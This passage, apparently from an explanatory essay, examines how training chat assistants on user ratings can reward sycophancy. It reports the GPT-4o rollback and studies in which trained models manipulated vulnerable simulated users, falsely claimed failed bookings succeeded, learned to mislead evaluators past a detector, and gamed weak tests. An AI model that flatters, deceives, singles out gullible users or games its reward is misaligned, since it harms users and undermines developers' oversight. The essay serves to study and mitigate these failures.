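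The researchers also tested a mock-up feedback form with 13 eBay users. Some of those asked to report a harmful answer or a technical fault skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked elsewhere, because they saw them as a simple vote. Ratings may therefore miss some of the most serious problems.

Privacy concerns may keep other people from giving feedback. Most of the products did not show who would see the feedback or what data would go with it. Any notice usually appeared only after the user had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which in some cases had already sent the vote. Most participants in the test were not very worried about sending their user ID, and a few doubted that a switch to leave it out would work. However, people who volunteer for an hour-long interview about feedback are probably less wary of giving it than people who never give any.

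Frik and colleagues recommend placing visible thumbs directly below each answer, with a short invitation in bold. The form should be the same on phones and the web, explain how the company will use the feedback, and thank the user. They also suggest a separate "Report a problem" option for serious cases. These changes should make feedback easier to give, but a mock-up test cannot show whether they would change the mix of people who give it.

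The mix of conversations that users rate can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, found that signs of vulnerability became more common in rated conversations with Claude between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have become more open about their problems, or different users may have started giving ratings. Better models could also have caused the rise by reducing complaints about simple failures. Suppose 500 of 1,000 rated conversations concern faulty code and 50 concern a personal crisis. If a new model halves the number about faulty code, the share about crises rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though there are still only 50 of them.

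The best remedy is to ask a random sample of users instead of waiting for volunteers. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) describes a live-streaming service that shows its questionnaire with a probability of 5%. The service asks only viewers who have watched for at least ten seconds, so its sample excludes those who leave sooner. Some viewers will also ignore the questions.

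### What pleases users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, four days after starting to release it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the update had added a reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how up to date the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the ratings from the other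 changes, so the ratings are a likely but unproven contributor.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. These tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same signal that training had just begun to reward, so they were poorly suited to showing that it was misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

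Experiments support the idea that people reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 2,405 people in the United States considered conflicts such as a quarrel with a friend. Some imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single AI reply. Another 800 chatted with an AI about a real conflict of their own over eight turns. The AI either endorsed the person's behaviour or disapproved of it.

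Participants rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. The same answers made them 25–62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in the live chats about real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions rather than later behaviour, and included no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments cannot show whether people were rewarding praise or punishing criticism.

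Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and user approval separately. They tested an ordinary version of GPT-5.4 mini, without added instructions, and three versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

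This suggests that users penalised candour more than they rewarded extra flattery. But the ordinary version was already sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one test. Each version had only about 50 users per task, too few to rule out a small benefit from flattery. The accuracy figures come from a separate set of questions, so the ratings do not show how people respond when an assistant corrects their factual mistakes.

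Other studies find that people dislike criticism, but they differ on how much agreement people want. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than other participants to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that ratings of trust and competence rose as answers went from critical to mildly affirming, then fell for openly sycophantic answers.

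User ratings can curb obvious flattery, but they are less likely to stop an assistant from agreeing a little too readily while sounding balanced. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair" when the models were only echoing their views.

### Ratings of conversations that may harm users

Ratings of real conversations raise a similar concern. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to look for three kinds of risk: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. Distorted beliefs were the most common severe risk, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million Claude conversations sampled. Examples of these risks included Claude confirming a user's belief that an organised group was following them, or writing every message a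 user sent to a romantic partner.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those where users had apparently adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgement and often regretted it. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then written things like "it wasn't me". Users can therefore give a low rating for harm they recognise, but not for harm they remain unaware of.

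These results do not show that users liked the risky parts of the conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a safer one. A lonely person might give a thumbs-up despite bad advice because they were grateful for the company. Whatever the reason for the ratings, a reward model fitted to them could still learn to favour the risky answers, just as one fitted to heart reactions learned to favour farewells.

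### Users who are open to manipulation

Even if most users give sensible ratings, a policy may learn to treat a minority differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users in four situations:

- A user tells an AI therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs again.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error.
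- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

A language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, which, unlike DPO, does not need pairs of answers to the same prompt. They then collected new conversations with the trained model and repeated the process.

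The original model behaved well in almost all cases, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming to have made bookings that had failed. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful after this training.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges, the model learned to encourage those users' urges and advise the others properly. It recognised them from traits in their character descriptions, such as gullibility or dependence on the therapist, and could still do so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

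Being rare does little to protect these users, because the best policy weighs the possible answers to each prompt separately. If the prompt shows that a particular user will reward encouragement, giving it to that user doesn't lower the ratings from anyone else. Their rarity also makes the problem hard to find. A developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with the vulnerable 2% (0.98⁵⁰).

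Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the policy usually has no information about them, while it may have a great deal about an ordinary user. The personas that let RLHI adjust answer length to each user could also show which users are easily persuaded. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

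Williams and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but harmful behaviour remained common even when this data made up 75% of the total. The data also raised scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The tests were a poor guide anyway, since many of the manipulative models scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as before training, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference.

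In the second repair, GPT-4o mini read the training conversations and removed the harmful ones. This often helped, but none of the four versions was best in every situation. The model could still learn from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking task, it stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o mini was worse at recognising this as harmful.

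All of these users were simulated, and some of the situations were contrived. For instance, the simulation gave users a good experience when they followed harmful advice, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that their results still matter if even a small share of real users give such ratings. Later evidence makes that assumption more plausible. Sharma and colleagues found approving ratings from people who had apparently adopted false beliefs, and Cursor's coding agent, which learned from real users' responses, began issuing invalid commands to avoid penalties. Neither case shows a deployed model singling out vulnerable users.

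### Errors that users cannot see

A satisfied user may not have noticed that the answer was wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on people's approval makes such errors harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

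For the questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers, so the second experiment tests user signals fairly directly. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest available tests, because people checking programs had tended to write only two or three simple tests.

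Thirty-five readers and ten programming students then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong human verdicts | Wrong answers that people accepted |
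|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the first row, people's verdicts were less accurate than chance after the model was trained. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

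The question-answering model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Nobody had instructed either model to mislead. A detection method based on a model's internal activations had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

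Real users can take longer than the three minutes that Wen and colleagues' paid evaluators had, and they may test an answer by acting on it. A programmer, for example, will often find out that a program crashes by running it. But many users put in less effort than those evaluators, who could earn a bonus and had the source passage when checking answers to questions. Some errors also have no visible effect for years. Someone who follows wrong pension advice may not find out until they retire.

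More recent work has similar findings. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment on a technical task in which sycophantic help could make it harder for users to correct their misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the users they identified as having adopted false beliefs continued to hold them.

User signals are least reliable on tasks that are already hard to supervise. Most people who ask for a mathematical proof cannot check it. They thank the model because the proof looks convincing, so training on their thanks rewards whatever makes a proof look convincing, even if the proof is wrong.

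### Separate rewards for safety and accuracy

Developers can offset the faults of user signals with other rewards, as Han and colleagues did when they trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions. They found that the reward for hearts tended to rise with the reward for helpfulness but conflict with the one for safety. Safety violations still increased in both versions trained on hearts.

The design may be partly responsible, because Han and colleagues applied the heart reward to ordinary user requests and the safety reward to deliberately provocative ones. A sycophantic answer to an ordinary request could therefore earn the heart reward without facing a safety penalty. Scoring each answer with every relevant reward would close this gap, though they considered it important to use each reward model on the kind of prompt it was trained on.

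A general reward for good behaviour may not be enough to stop models from encouraging harmful dependence. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to invite such dependence, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and selected answers with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring answers barely changed the share that encouraged dependence. The reward model did not reinforce users' apparent preference for such answers, but it did not counteract it either.

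A reward meant to improve accuracy has to check more than users can. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward tested programs only on the two easiest cases, and the model learned to pass those without getting better at the full task. Harder tests or expert checks can catch errors that users miss, but they cost more.

### Later outcomes and later questions

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Training on return visits, the obvious measure of that satisfaction, is difficult and could reinforce sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the AI that had distorted their judgement.

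Outcomes are better training signals when they depend on something other than the user's opinion of the assistant. A developer can check whether code still works after a month or whether a shop found a missing parcel. Personal advice rarely has such a clear result, and the user may never report it.

Developers can ask users again later how satisfied they are with the advice they received. Suppose 85% of a random sample are satisfied with flattering advice at first but only 65% are a month later, while satisfaction with frank advice rises from 70% to 72%. Frank advice then has the higher satisfaction rate after a month, despite starting lower. Developers can treat the immediate ratings like labels from a biased AI judge and use the smaller set of later answers to correct them.

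Sharma and colleagues likewise suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. Their data show that a later question can detect regret about a message the user should not have sent, but will miss a false belief the user still holds, because that user will report being satisfied. The people the advice harmed most may also have stopped using the product, so the developer would need to contact them outside it.

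### Limits on the weight of user signals

A developer can also limit how much user signals count in the total reward. Suppose a main reward prefers a frank answer to a flattering one by 1 point. The user reward prefers the flattering answer by 2 points for a typical user and by 4 for someone who especially likes praise. If the user reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the total advantage of the frank answer for the typical user is

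$$(1 - w) \times 1 - w \times 2 = 1 - 3w$$

For the second user it is 1 − 5w. With β at 0.1 and a policy that starts out equally likely to write either answer, the best policy flatters them this often:

| Weight on the user reward | Typical user | User who especially likes praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 7.6% | 92% |
| 0.40 | 88% | almost 100% |

The change is abrupt because the policy strongly favours whichever answer has the higher total, so a modest increase in the weight of user ratings can sharply change a model's behaviour. This fits OpenAI's description of several small changes tipping the balance. At a weight of 0.25, the model would also look fairly safe in a test on typical users but would fail those most open to flattery.

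Limiting the size of the user reward would address this more directly. If no answer could gain more than 2 points from it, the policy would treat both users in the table alike. But the policy would also respond less to strong but harmless preferences, such as a blind user's need for answers without tables. The limit works only if the main reward is higher for the better answer. If the user can't detect an error and the main reward doesn't penalize it, no choice of weights will correct it.
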